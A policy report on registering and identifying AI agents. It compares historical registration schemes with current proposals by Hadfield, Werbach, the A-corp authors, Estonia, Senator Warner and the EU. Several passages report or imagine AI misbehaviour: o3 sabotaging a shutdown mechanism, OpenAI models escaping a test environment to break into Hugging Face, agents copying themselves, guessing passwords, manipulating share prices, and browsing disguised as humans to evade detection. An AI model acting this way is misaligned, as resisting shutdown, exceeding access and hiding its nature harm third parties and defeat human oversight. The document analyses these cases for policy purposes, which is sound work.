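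The lack of evidence doesn't prove that registration has no effect. Most countries introduced it nationwide, often because they were worried about rising crime, so it is hard to say what would have happened without it. In Mexico, extortion rose by 40% during the three years of the first registration scheme, according to *From anonymity to accountability*, an article by the software company Cerillion. The register is unlikely to have caused this increase, but it didn't prevent it. Criminals can use stolen SIM cards or buy ones registered to somebody else, so tracing the number leads the police to the wrong person.

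Mexico repealed that scheme, and in 2022 its Supreme Court struck down a second one, which would have collected biometric data. A new telecommunications law brought registration back in 2025. Mauritius withdrew its 2023 rules in December 2024, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*, and operators had to delete their stored photographs.

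The evidence that registration has kept people from using phones is better than the evidence that it has reduced crime. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* reports that in some countries the poorest people often can't buy or register a SIM card because they have no identity documents, and that undocumented migrants can have the same problem. The total number of blocked Nigerian lines overstates how many people lost phone service, because some of those lines must have been spare or abandoned.

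### Nuclear power: a safety finding before operation

Civil nuclear power had much stricter rules. Until 1954 American companies couldn't own a reactor, because a 1946 act reserved reactors and their fuel for the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors, but only with a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission before construction and a licence before operation. The Commission had to find that a plant would adequately protect the public's health and safety. Reactor operators also had to pass an examination.

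A company could start building a reactor before proving it was safe to run. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission gave a group of utilities a permit to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had doubts. Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the Commission would make its final safety finding before the reactor could run. The Commission later licensed Fermi 1, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. Nobody was hurt, but the accident is a reminder that an authority can misjudge a technology it licenses.

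A register of reactors would have added little, since there were few of them and everyone knew where they were. It also wouldn't have addressed the companies' main worry, being sued after an accident. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded that year by adding $500 million of government cover and capping total liability at $560 million. Unlike the $50 limit on credit card losses, this cap protected the companies rather than the public.

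Nuclear power is a rare example of a technology that was licensed before use, grew for a while and then stalled. Its share of American electricity rose from about 1% in 1970 to nearly 20% in 1990, but utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Historians still argue about how much regulation contributed to the cancellations, because construction costs and interest rates were also rising and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

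### Medicines: approval before registration

People have taken medicines for thousands of years, so medicine as a whole didn't need permission before it spread. After a disaster, American law began to require permission for each new drug.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in poisonous diethylene glycol. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company hadn't tested it for safety, and the law didn't require it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Inspectors searched sales records and visited doctors and druggists, and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. They traced nearly all of the product without a register of drug makers, but only after people had died from drinking it.

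The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could begin selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it.

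The 1962 law also required drug makers to register their establishments with the FDA every year. The United States therefore required proof of safety 24 years before it had a general register of drug makers, the reverse of the order that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly suggest.

The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year afterwards. Critics replied that the number had started falling before 1962 and that some of the drugs kept off the market may not have worked. Americans' use of medicines nevertheless kept growing.

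People will also take products that nobody has approved. In 1994 Congress confirmed that dietary supplements don't need the approval that drugs do, and more than half of American adults now take them. A pill can evidently become popular without proof of safety, though such proof may make people more willing to take a powerful new drug.

### What separates the groups

The usual examples are not representative because they leave out technologies that spread without registering their users, registers that failed, and technologies for which a register would have been far too weak. Five features might explain the differences.

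| | Serious danger to strangers | Few or costly units | Visible in public | Gatekeeper able to check | Benefit for registering | Users or makers registered or licensed before mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes | At first | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Mostly |
| Bicycles | Rarely | No | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Internet | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wi-Fi | No | No | No | Rarely | No | No |
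| CB radio | Rarely | No | No | No | Little | Yes, but many ignored it |
| Prepaid phones | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New medicines | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Danger to strangers explains why New York treated cars differently from bicycles, but it doesn't explain why medicines are licensed before use, since the patient takes most of the risk. It also doesn't explain why British factory boilers, which endangered workers, never faced regular government inspection.

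The last column corresponds more closely to whether units are few or expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission could spend years on one reactor, while an FCC examiner had about two minutes for each CB application. But M-Pesa identified millions of Kenyan customers, because small shops shared the work and most people already had identity cards.

Car plates worked better than CB call signs partly because other people could see them. But visibility is neither sufficient nor necessary for a government to require identification. Bicycles are as visible as cars and usually don't need plates. Nobody can see a bank account, yet banks have to identify their customers more thoroughly than most car registries do.

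Gatekeepers make a register much easier to enforce. Early number plates worked without them because the police could check cars on the road. Internet providers could have asked every customer for an identity card, but most governments didn't require it. Gatekeepers can also enforce SIM card registration, although nobody has demonstrated its benefits.

The last feature is a benefit for the person who registers. New York's motorists got access to the roads, and Japanese cyclists have a better chance of recovering a stolen bicycle. A CB user got little from a licence except the right to do what unlicensed users were already doing, along with a greater risk of being fined. Prepaid phones are the exception, because their owners gained almost nothing by registering and did it to avoid losing service. A government can do without a benefit if a gatekeeper will cut off people who don't register, but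 CB had no such gatekeeper.

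## Proposals to identify and register AI agents

None of the national digital identity systems that Blycha and colleagues surveyed in November 2026 covers AI agents yet. But legal scholars have designed several registers for agents, and a few governments have drafted laws. The plans differ most on whether anyone has to check the register and what an owner gains by joining it. Number plates and CB licences also differed on these two points.

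### A public register that counterparties must check

Hadfield wants the law to give agents "public, durable, and traceable identification". The person or business behind an agent would register it, and the register would record who is legally responsible for the agent and where to deliver court papers. Legislators would still have to decide who should be responsible. They could make the user who sent the agent out strictly liable for whatever it does, or hold the developer of the underlying model responsible instead, and the register would work either way. If they later let agents own property and go to court in their own name, the register would also record each agent's assets.

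As with Hadfield's register of AI models, anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its entry, and an authority could revoke its registration if the agent had broken the law or its developer hadn't trained it as the law required. An unregistered agent could still run, but it would struggle to find lawful customers. Hadfield expects legislators to write the training rules later, which would turn registration into licensing.

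Companies are also exploring private registers. Hadfield objects that a private register can govern only its members and the parties to a deal. An agent can also harm people who are neither, and Hadfield thinks protecting them requires a public register.

### Private registries and pseudonyms

The design that Hadfield published with Hendrycks and Wu in August 2026 has no public register and no duty to check. It came out of a two-day workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield and colleagues write that the design would need no new law or government body, and that companies could start with existing and proposed technical standards.

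An agent would register with a private registry, which would tie it to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and issue it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In the web login standards that use this term, "pairwise" means that each website sees a different identifier for the same user. If the registries follow this usage, two shops couldn't compare records and work out that they had dealt with the same agent, whereas a number plate looks the same to everyone. The extra privacy would also mean that ten shops with complaints about one agent wouldn't know they shared a problem unless the registry told them.

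The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. The profile would name the agent's principal, provider and AI models, list the tests that the agent or its models had undergone, and state what the agent may do and who approved this. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through legal process after the agent had caused harm.

A shop could choose to ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that its identifier exists, or ask for particular facts from the profile.

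### One purchase, from registration to lawsuit

Suppose the owner of a small toy company asks an agent to buy a market report on wooden toys for up to $1,000. Under the August design, this invented purchase might go as follows:

1. The agent's provider registers it. The registry confirms who the owner is and records that the agent acts for the owner. The profile states that the agent may spend up to $1,000 on market research this month. The owner's name goes into escrow.
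2. The agent finds a report for $900, licensed for a single reader. It gives the publisher an identifier that the registry has created for its dealings with that publisher.
3. The publisher decides how much to check. It might not bother for a $5 article, but for $900 it asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may spend that much. The registry confirms both without naming the owner.
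4. The agent pays, attaches proof of the owner's instruction and downloads the report. The publisher stores the identifier with the sale and puts a hidden mark in the file.
5. The agent posts the whole report on a public website to get other agents' opinions of it. The publisher loses sales, finds the copy and uses the hidden mark to look up the identifier.
6. The publisher asks the registry who is behind the identifier. After legal process, the escrow holder releases the owner's name, and the publisher sues.

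The publisher can learn only the owner's name from the registry. Liability law determines whether the owner has to pay for something the agent did without instructions. If the agent paid by card, the publisher might not need the registry, because a court could order the card company to disclose who paid. The identifier would be more useful if the agent had paid in cryptocurrency.

Hadfield and colleagues don't make clear how hard it should be to get data from the registry. They write that people could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry, but also that escrowed data should be released only through "due process of law". A court order could easily cost more than the publisher lost, yet Hadfield's main argument for registers is that they make tracing cheap.

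Now suppose that the agent, while looking for a cheaper copy, guesses a password and breaks into a second publisher's archive. This publisher never sold the agent anything or asked for an identifier. It has only a network address, which may lead to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. Voluntary checks don't help this publisher, which is the problem Hadfield raised about private registers. Hadfield and colleagues introduce their proposal with a similar harm, a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. People eventually traced those agents to OpenAI without any agent ID, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that future attacks could be harder to trace.

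This design would not legally require agents to have identifiers. An agent without an identifier would lose only the business of people who ask for one. Particular industries could be stricter and require an identifier before an agent can, for example, open a bank account, rent AI chips or make biological materials.

### Limited liability for those who register

Werbach's scheme is also voluntary, but it gives owners a reason to join. It has three tiers:

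- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration adds a record of what the agent is for, who deploys it, what data it may use and how independently it acts. In exchange, the deployer gets legal protections.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond and a contract, readable by both people and software, that settles how the parties will resolve disputes.

Werbach borrows limited liability from company law as an incentive to register. Courts could take it away from owners who abused it, as they sometimes do with companies. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. Insurers, courts and customers could consult the register. An unregistered agent could still operate under ordinary law, but its deployer would get none of the protections.

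This resembles the British companies acts of 1844 and 1855, which together offered limited liability to registered companies, and it raises the same question of who bears the losses. If standard registration limits the deployer's liability and only full registration requires a bond, someone harmed by an agent in the middle tier might have someone to sue but be unable to recover all their losses.

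Blycha and colleagues object instead that Werbach's remedies come after the agent has acted. In their design, the owner registers the agent together with a machine-readable statement of its authority. Each party's software then checks every proposed action against that statement and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a human. A regulator could require the companies it supervises to refuse any agent without a valid registration. This would prevent some harm that a register alone could only help to trace, as long as someone can write down an agent's authority precisely enough for software to apply it.

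### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make the most far-reaching proposal. They would create the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A national register would record its owners and its public cryptographic key. An agent would sign each contract with the matching private key, and anyone could check the signature against the register in a fraction of a second. HTTPS certificates already work this way.

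The register could also record limits on each agent's authority. For example, an agent might be allowed to commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, in one market and until a certain date. If it tried to sign a larger contract, the check would fail. This would improve on ordinary company law, under which outsiders often can't see what a manager is authorised to do.

The A-corp would be bound by anything an agent signed with a valid key, even if the AI managing the company had trusted the wrong agent. The company could lose its assets, and its human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The risk of losing assets is meant to make the managing AIs choose their fellow agents carefully, since an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything.

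The proposal would eventually make this registration compulsory for agents whose actions affect the public. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials or share liability for what it did, and unregistered agents would lose access to the ordinary financial system. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and healthcare. The credentials needn't show the owner's name to every shop, just as a shop can accept a payment card without knowing much about the cardholder.

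*How to Count AIs* gives several reasons why voluntary registration would not be enough, and they also apply to the August design. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to ask for its credentials first. A dishonest agent can fake its credentials. Money launderers don't want to know whom they are dealing with, and many honest businesses would rather not pay for checks that might drive customers away.

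A duty to check would work indirectly, by making it hard for an unregistered agent to buy the computing power it runs on, though it would not help the pedestrian at the moment of the crash either. Sellers of computing power would therefore be the most important gatekeepers in the scheme, but an agent running on its owner's own machine would avoid their checks.

The larger worry is that owners would use A-corps to avoid responsibility. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could offload liability onto agents that have legal personhood, and they doubt that accountability requires giving agents that status. *How to Count AIs* predicts that customers with a lot at stake will refuse to deal with an A-corp that has too little money. They may well refuse, but the pedestrian can't choose whether to deal with an A-corp.

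Some legislators are considering the idea. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Delaware introduced a proposal in July 2026 for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", and Argentina's Congress was considering a similar law proposed by President Javier Milei. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software, but those laws were written for cryptocurrency projects, not AI agents.

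### Estonia's agent code

When Prime Minister Michal announced in June 2026 that Estonia would create digital identities for AI agents, Bloomberg reported that the country would grant bots legal rights. Ilves (2026) replied in *Built for Delegation* that the plan was much more modest. Estonians already have official digital identities and can authorise other people to act for them online, and the government wanted to extend this system to software.

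The Estonian Government said that a person or company would be able to limit an agent's powers. An agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document or make payments up to a certain amount. The government wanted to avoid making people give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

Daily Baltic reports that by October the plan no longer allowed companies to register agents in the first stage and limited each individual to one. A shared register would link the agent's code to that person, so the authorities could look up whose agent it was. The minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

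Cybernetica sent the government 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft contradictory, badly prepared and potentially dangerous. Its main security worry was that people might give broad powers to an agent less well protected than their own ID card. Limits on an agent's powers, like those in the June plan, would reduce this danger, but a code that shows only whose agent it is would not. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline.

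The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill in November. It would amend the Public Information Act, so it needs a vote in parliament. Registration seems to be voluntary from Teige's description, so an agent without a code could presumably operate as before. If online services accept the code, people could let an agent use those services openly instead of having it log in as its owner.

### Senator Warner's registry

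Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of a bill would give registered AI agents access to websites that can now turn them away. The stated purpose of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, 2026).

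The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that Senator Warner's draft bill would apply to online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to maintain an interface that lets agents act for their users on fair terms. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a platform could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered, it repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or the user withdrew consent. Platforms could charge fees that reflected the cost and risk of giving agents access.

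In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and act in the user's interest. It could not use the user's data for advertising. The agent would need the user's specific consent before passing its authority to another agent, and the provider would have to keep records that the user could review. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* adds that the provider would have to link each agent to its human operator.

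The registry would let the government "approve innovative user services" and quickly curtail those that violated consumers' trust, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Independent bodies could certify an agent, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the certificate would create a presumption that the provider was obeying the law. Providers that broke the rules could face civil penalties for each user affected. Paubox reports that the FTC could remove such a provider from the registry but could not forbid platforms from dealing with it. A removed provider would therefore lose its guaranteed access, which makes the registry partly a licensing scheme.

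The bill is at an early stage. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said in a statement of 21 July that he "is introducing" it, but the bill number is blank in the published draft.

### The European Union and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk AI systems, including some that employers use to choose staff. Blycha and colleagues explain that the provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. This applies even if the provider has concluded that a system on the high-risk list isn't actually high-risk. The database doesn't record what a system may do on someone's behalf.

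The database is also part of a wider product safety regime, under which providers must show that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU has therefore passed a registration law but does not yet have a working register of high-risk AI.

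Vietnam may start identifying AI agents sooner. A draft law presented to its National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identity to software and let officials link a program to its owner or manager. China already registers algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, though not agents as such.

### Identifiers from industry

Companies have built their own identifiers while legislators debate. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent in a company's systems an identity that administrators can manage. The Agent2Agent Protocol sets out how agents from different companies communicate, and lets each agent publish a card that describes it. Such tools can show that an agent exists and that some system authorised it. Blycha and colleagues point out that these tools can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the right to authorise it.

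Payment firms need to know more, because someone has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy. A month later Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop check an agent's cryptographic signature and confirm that Visa has approved the agent. Visa can therefore use its own private list to refuse agents, without relying on a public register.

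Hadfield and colleagues think these payment protocols don't address the danger that a rogue agent could accumulate a lot of money. They suggest restricting the kinds of payment agents can make and agreeing on procedures for freezing suspect accounts. But strict rules might drive agents to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identity and payments are hard to reverse. They consider it too onerous to extend customer identification to the whole economy, and would rather start by having developers train agents not to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to.

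Common standards are still mostly drafts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents. Warner's bill would direct NIST to find open protocols that let a website check an agent's identity and registration, or to develop them if none exist.

### What registration would allow

Registration gave New York's motorists access to the roads and British motorists a higher speed limit. The proposals for AI agents offer much less consistent rewards.

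| Proposal | Kind of regime | What it would newly allow |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's public register | Compulsory registration, with licensing if training rules follow | Nothing directly |
| August 2026 design | Voluntary identification and registration | Nothing directly |
| Werbach's tiers | Voluntary registration | Running an agent with limited liability |
| A-corp | Registration, eventually compulsory | Companies with AI managers |
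| Estonia's bill | Voluntary identification and registration | Using online services under an agent's own code, if they accept it |
| Warner's bill | Registration with optional certification and some features of licensing | Access to large platforms that can now refuse agents |
| EU database | Registration within a product safety regime | Nothing |

Warner's bill comes closest to New York's 1901 law, because it would stop large platforms from shutting out agents whose providers had registered. Amazon has gone to court to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent, so registration could lift a restriction that agents already face. But the platforms have more to lose than the towns did, because an agent that compares prices for its user may ignore the advertisements that help pay for the site.

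A-corps would remove a different barrier, Delaware's current requirement that company directors be human. Because of it, an AI agent can run a business there only with people formally in charge. Werbach's proposed limited liability would change less, since a business can already form an ordinary company and have it deploy the agent.

The law already allows people to use agents to shop and make contracts, so Hadfield's register and the August design would not lift a legal ban. Their supporters expect a less direct benefit: more people will deal with agents once they know whom to sue. If they are right, registered agents should find customers that unregistered agents cannot. A voluntary registry could show whether this happens before any legislature makes registration compulsory.

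## How well the precedents fit AI agents

AI agents can harm strangers, which was New York's reason for putting numbers on cars but not on bicycles. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment in which agents trained to trade shares learned, without being asked, to push up a price and then sell. But early cars were expensive, easy to see and impossible to copy. AI agents are none of these, so anyone setting up a register of agents has to decide what to count, a problem that car registries never had.

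The same article uses an invented story set in 2030 to illustrate the problem. Someone accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a group of small, free models examines nearby networks. Three months later two FBI agents knock on the door, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist. The records name an AI agent that approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

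### What one entry would stand for

The individuation problem is the difficulty of saying where one AI agent ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give six reasons for it. Many copies can work on one task, and so can models from different companies. A developer can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Some agents last for seconds and others for years. A copy may or may not include the original's memory, and two copies can then develop differently. Nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, so people have to infer them from its behaviour, which can be misleading.

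People already use registers to track things whose parts or members change. A car stays the same car in the records after its owner replaces the engine, and a company can outlive all its founders. Copying is the new difficulty, because an AI agent, unlike a car, can be copied many times in a second and the copies can later be merged.

A register could use any of several units, each with a drawback.

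| One entry for each | What a victim would learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which company trained it | Millions of people may use the same model |
| Provider | Which company runs the service | The victim still has to find out which customer was responsible |
| Principal | Who is answerable | All of one person's agents look alike |
| Running copy | Which copy acted | A copy may last for seconds, and one task may use dozens |

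The simplest approach is to count principals rather than individual drones or agents. American hobbyists put one registration number on all their drones, and Estonia's plan would start with one agent per person. Daily Baltic reports that the government wants to see how this works before it considers going further. But one registered agent could still make many copies of itself, and a single code wouldn't show which copy did what. A website that had trouble with one copy would have to accept or refuse them all.

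Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can track an agent's genealogy and permissions over time, and that works for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. The number of entries needn't rule this out, since browsers already check billions of website certificates a day. Confirming a principal's identity is slow, but a registry would need to do it only once for each person. After that, the registry would have to rely on whoever runs the agents to report every copy.

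### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity that a register might be designed to establish. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity picks out a lasting AI entity with coherent goals of its own, so that the law can reward or punish the AI directly.

A number plate provides thin identity. It marks a lasting machine that makes no decisions, so that people can find the owner. The New York judge who upheld number plates in 1904 expected the owner to lead the police to the driver. Tracing an AI agent may lead only to an owner who chose none of the steps that caused the harm. Thick identity is closer to a driver's licence, which belongs to whoever makes the decisions and can be suspended by a court.

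Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will need both. They imagine a Walmart employee who murders people. It may be right to hold Walmart liable if it chose or supervised the employee carelessly, but a legal system that could punish only Walmart would be absurd. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the murders by not committing them. Similarly, an agent's owner may take reasonable care and still fail to foresee what the agent does, and checking every step would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

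Punishment works only if it reaches the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. To deter AI agents by punishment, a court would have to know whether an agent's copies share its goals.

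Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Perhaps some models treat the survival of a copy as their own, though there is little evidence on this. The results may only show that small changes in wording change what models do. If so, their goals may not be stable enough for a fine to influence them predictably.

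Cars and aircraft provide no evidence about thick identity, because no legislature has tried to deter the machines themselves. The closest precedent is the company, which a court can fine even after all its employees have changed. The A-corp proposal therefore relies on company law for good reason, but companies have always had people in them who could understand a threat of punishment.

Thin identity is a more modest aim, but legislation can still fail to achieve it. Argentina's bill, which the government sent to Congress in May 2026, would require a company run by AI to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents cause. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article objects that the bill provides no registry, digital keys or disclosure of the real owners, so a victim may not be able to tell which company's agents were responsible.

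### Spotting an undeclared agent

A police officer can see at once that a car has no plate, but a website's operator often can't tell that a visitor is an AI agent, because the agent may use an ordinary browser and press the same buttons as a person.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most don't disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* gives the number as 21. Only seven agents had stable published details that a website could use to verify them. Nearly as many made their traffic look like a person's, and one agent's makers advertised that it browsed "like a human".

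Websites may be able to recognise agents anyway. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) compared how people and seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Wang's method detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one.

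Seven agents is a small sample, though, and developers can change how an agent types. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined six popular web agents and found features for avoiding detection in all the open-source ones. Any detection method that works today could therefore stop working after an update.

Detection also doesn't identify the principal. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a way to tell which AI model is controlling a browser from its actions on the page, in tests where every model used the same browser software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses traffic timing, network data and browser behaviour to work out which kind of agent is visiting. Both methods are like recognising a car's make and model, which narrows a search but doesn't reveal the owner.

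Detection would make registration easier to enforce, since a website that recognised an undeclared agent could turn it away. It would also help enforce the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bipartisan American bill. According to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026), the bill would require operators of AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, to disclose the crawlers' identity and purpose to the sites they visit. Without reliable detection, such a law would mainly affect companies willing to obey it.

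### Who could check

The developers of AI models may be best placed to enforce registration. Nearly all the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so three companies could refuse to serve most unregistered agents, whereas no companies had comparable control over CB radio.

But a model's developer often deals with the company that built an agent rather than the person using it. The AI Agent Index warns that when several companies supply parts of an agent, no single one is clearly responsible. A court could trace the user by asking each company to name its customer, much as record companies made internet providers identify people who shared music. That takes time, and it fails if one company kept no records.

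People can also avoid these developers, for good or harmful purposes, by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models, was investigating an intrusion when the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked some of its analysis. The team ran an open-weight model on its own systems instead, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

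A developer could train an open-weight model to identify itself, but users may be able to remove that training. *How to Count AIs* cites a case in which users stripped most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's open models. Cloud companies could still check customers who rent powerful computers, but not people who run a small model at home.

Banks are the easiest gatekeepers to recruit because they already have to identify their customers. An agent that pays from its owner's account is therefore traceable without a new register. But an agent may not need a bank to break into a computer or defame someone.

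The precedents also fit AI agents less well when the operators are foreign. The 1919 aviation convention dealt with foreign aircraft by giving each one a single nationality. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib likewise suggest that countries recognise each other's registers, since an agent registered in Delaware might do business in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Governments would first have to agree on which agents belong to which country. After Estonia announced its plan, Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents Personal Identification Codes* asked whether it would cover agents that people in Estonia use, that Estonian firms develop, or that handle data from Estonia.

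A country can tell its own banks and platforms to refuse unregistered foreign AI agents. This should get foreign businesses that want customers in that country to register their agents, but it gives a foreign hacker no reason to register.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of an AI agent harming a stranger is the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and said it had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment.

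People traced the harm to a developer within days, without a register of agents. Critics of registration can fairly cite this, but the developer's identity became public because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agent did but hadn't learned from that alone whose agent it was.

A register probably wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI was testing the models internally and hadn't yet released one of them, so it would have had little reason to register them for dealing with the public. Hugging Face also had no chance to ask for an identifier, because it never agreed to deal with the agent.

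Hadfield and colleagues reply that the next case could be harder, because a malicious operator might hide the evidence or an AI with no human principal might run on poorly monitored computers. They are probably right that nobody would come forward in such a case. But such an operator or AI probably wouldn't register either, so a register would help only if sellers of computing power had already refused to serve them.

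Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a different remedy in a House bill that would create new security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Congress responded to exploding steamboats in a similar way, with safety rules.

### A late start

It is too late to register AI agents before anyone uses them, and probably too late to register them before they are common. The AI Agent Index found that developers launched the 30 agents it covers, or gave them major updates, in 2024 and 2025, and that releases were accelerating sharply. The *2025 Year In Review* from Known Agents, which sells bot-tracking tools, estimates that bots made up about 40% of website traffic in 2025. New AI-related bots accounted for 29% of bot traffic, or about 12% of all traffic. By August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues were citing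 a Cloudflare report that put non-human traffic above 50%.

Traffic is a crude measure of use because AI-related bots include crawlers that gather text for training models, and an agent comparing prices may load far more pages than a shopper would. In a 2025 survey by Boston Consulting Group, 81% of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping, and 42% would let it do all their shopping for at least one type of product. These are expectations, and what people end up doing may differ.

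AI agents are in a similar position to hobby drones, which were already common when registration began in 2015. The Federal Aviation Administration could still make Remote ID a condition of riskier flights, because those flights already needed its permission. No authority has a similar power over most of what AI agents do. A legislature that wanted to offer permission in exchange for identification would first have to restrict something agents do by themselves, such as renting AI chips or ordering biological materials.

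Waiting would make registration harder to introduce. The AI Agent Index ranks agents by autonomy, with higher levels meaning less human involvement. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents are at 4 or 5. Business agents designed for level 1 or 2 operate at levels 3 to 5 once companies deploy them, so a register that recorded only the design would understate how independently they act. Once people depend on agents that work without confirmation, registration would offer them only what they already have, as the CB licence did.

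### Privacy and exclusion

A list of the places where cameras recorded a car's plate can reveal a good deal about its driver, but an agent's records could reveal much more about its user. According to Daily Baltic, the Estonian minister in charge of the agent code said that people already use agents to analyse their email and review their bank balances. People may also ask an agent about an illness or a divorce.

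Hadfield and colleagues accept that agent IDs could expose sensitive information, especially if central registries store it. They want registries to collect little and to have clear rules about who can use the data and for what purpose. Such rules can change. California, for example, began suspending driver's licences over unpaid child support and truancy. Data can also leak, as it did from two popular South Korean sites in 2011.

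The pseudonymous design addresses part of the problem by hiding the owner's name from shops and making it harder for them to combine their records. But the registry can still connect the identifiers, so people would have to trust it instead of the shops. If every shop contacted the registry before a sale, the registry could also build a history of each person's purchases. A shop could check a signed credential without contacting the registry, but it might then accept one that the registry had recently revoked.

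Governments are a greater worry than shops. The August design would release escrowed data only through due process of law, which protects people poorly where courts aren't independent. A government could use such a registry to find out which citizens had sent agents to read banned news sites.

Registration could improve privacy in one way. As the Estonian Government argued in June, an agent with its own credentials needn't see everything its owner can. This is a good argument for limiting what agents can do, but a bank or an email provider can issue a limited credential without a national register.

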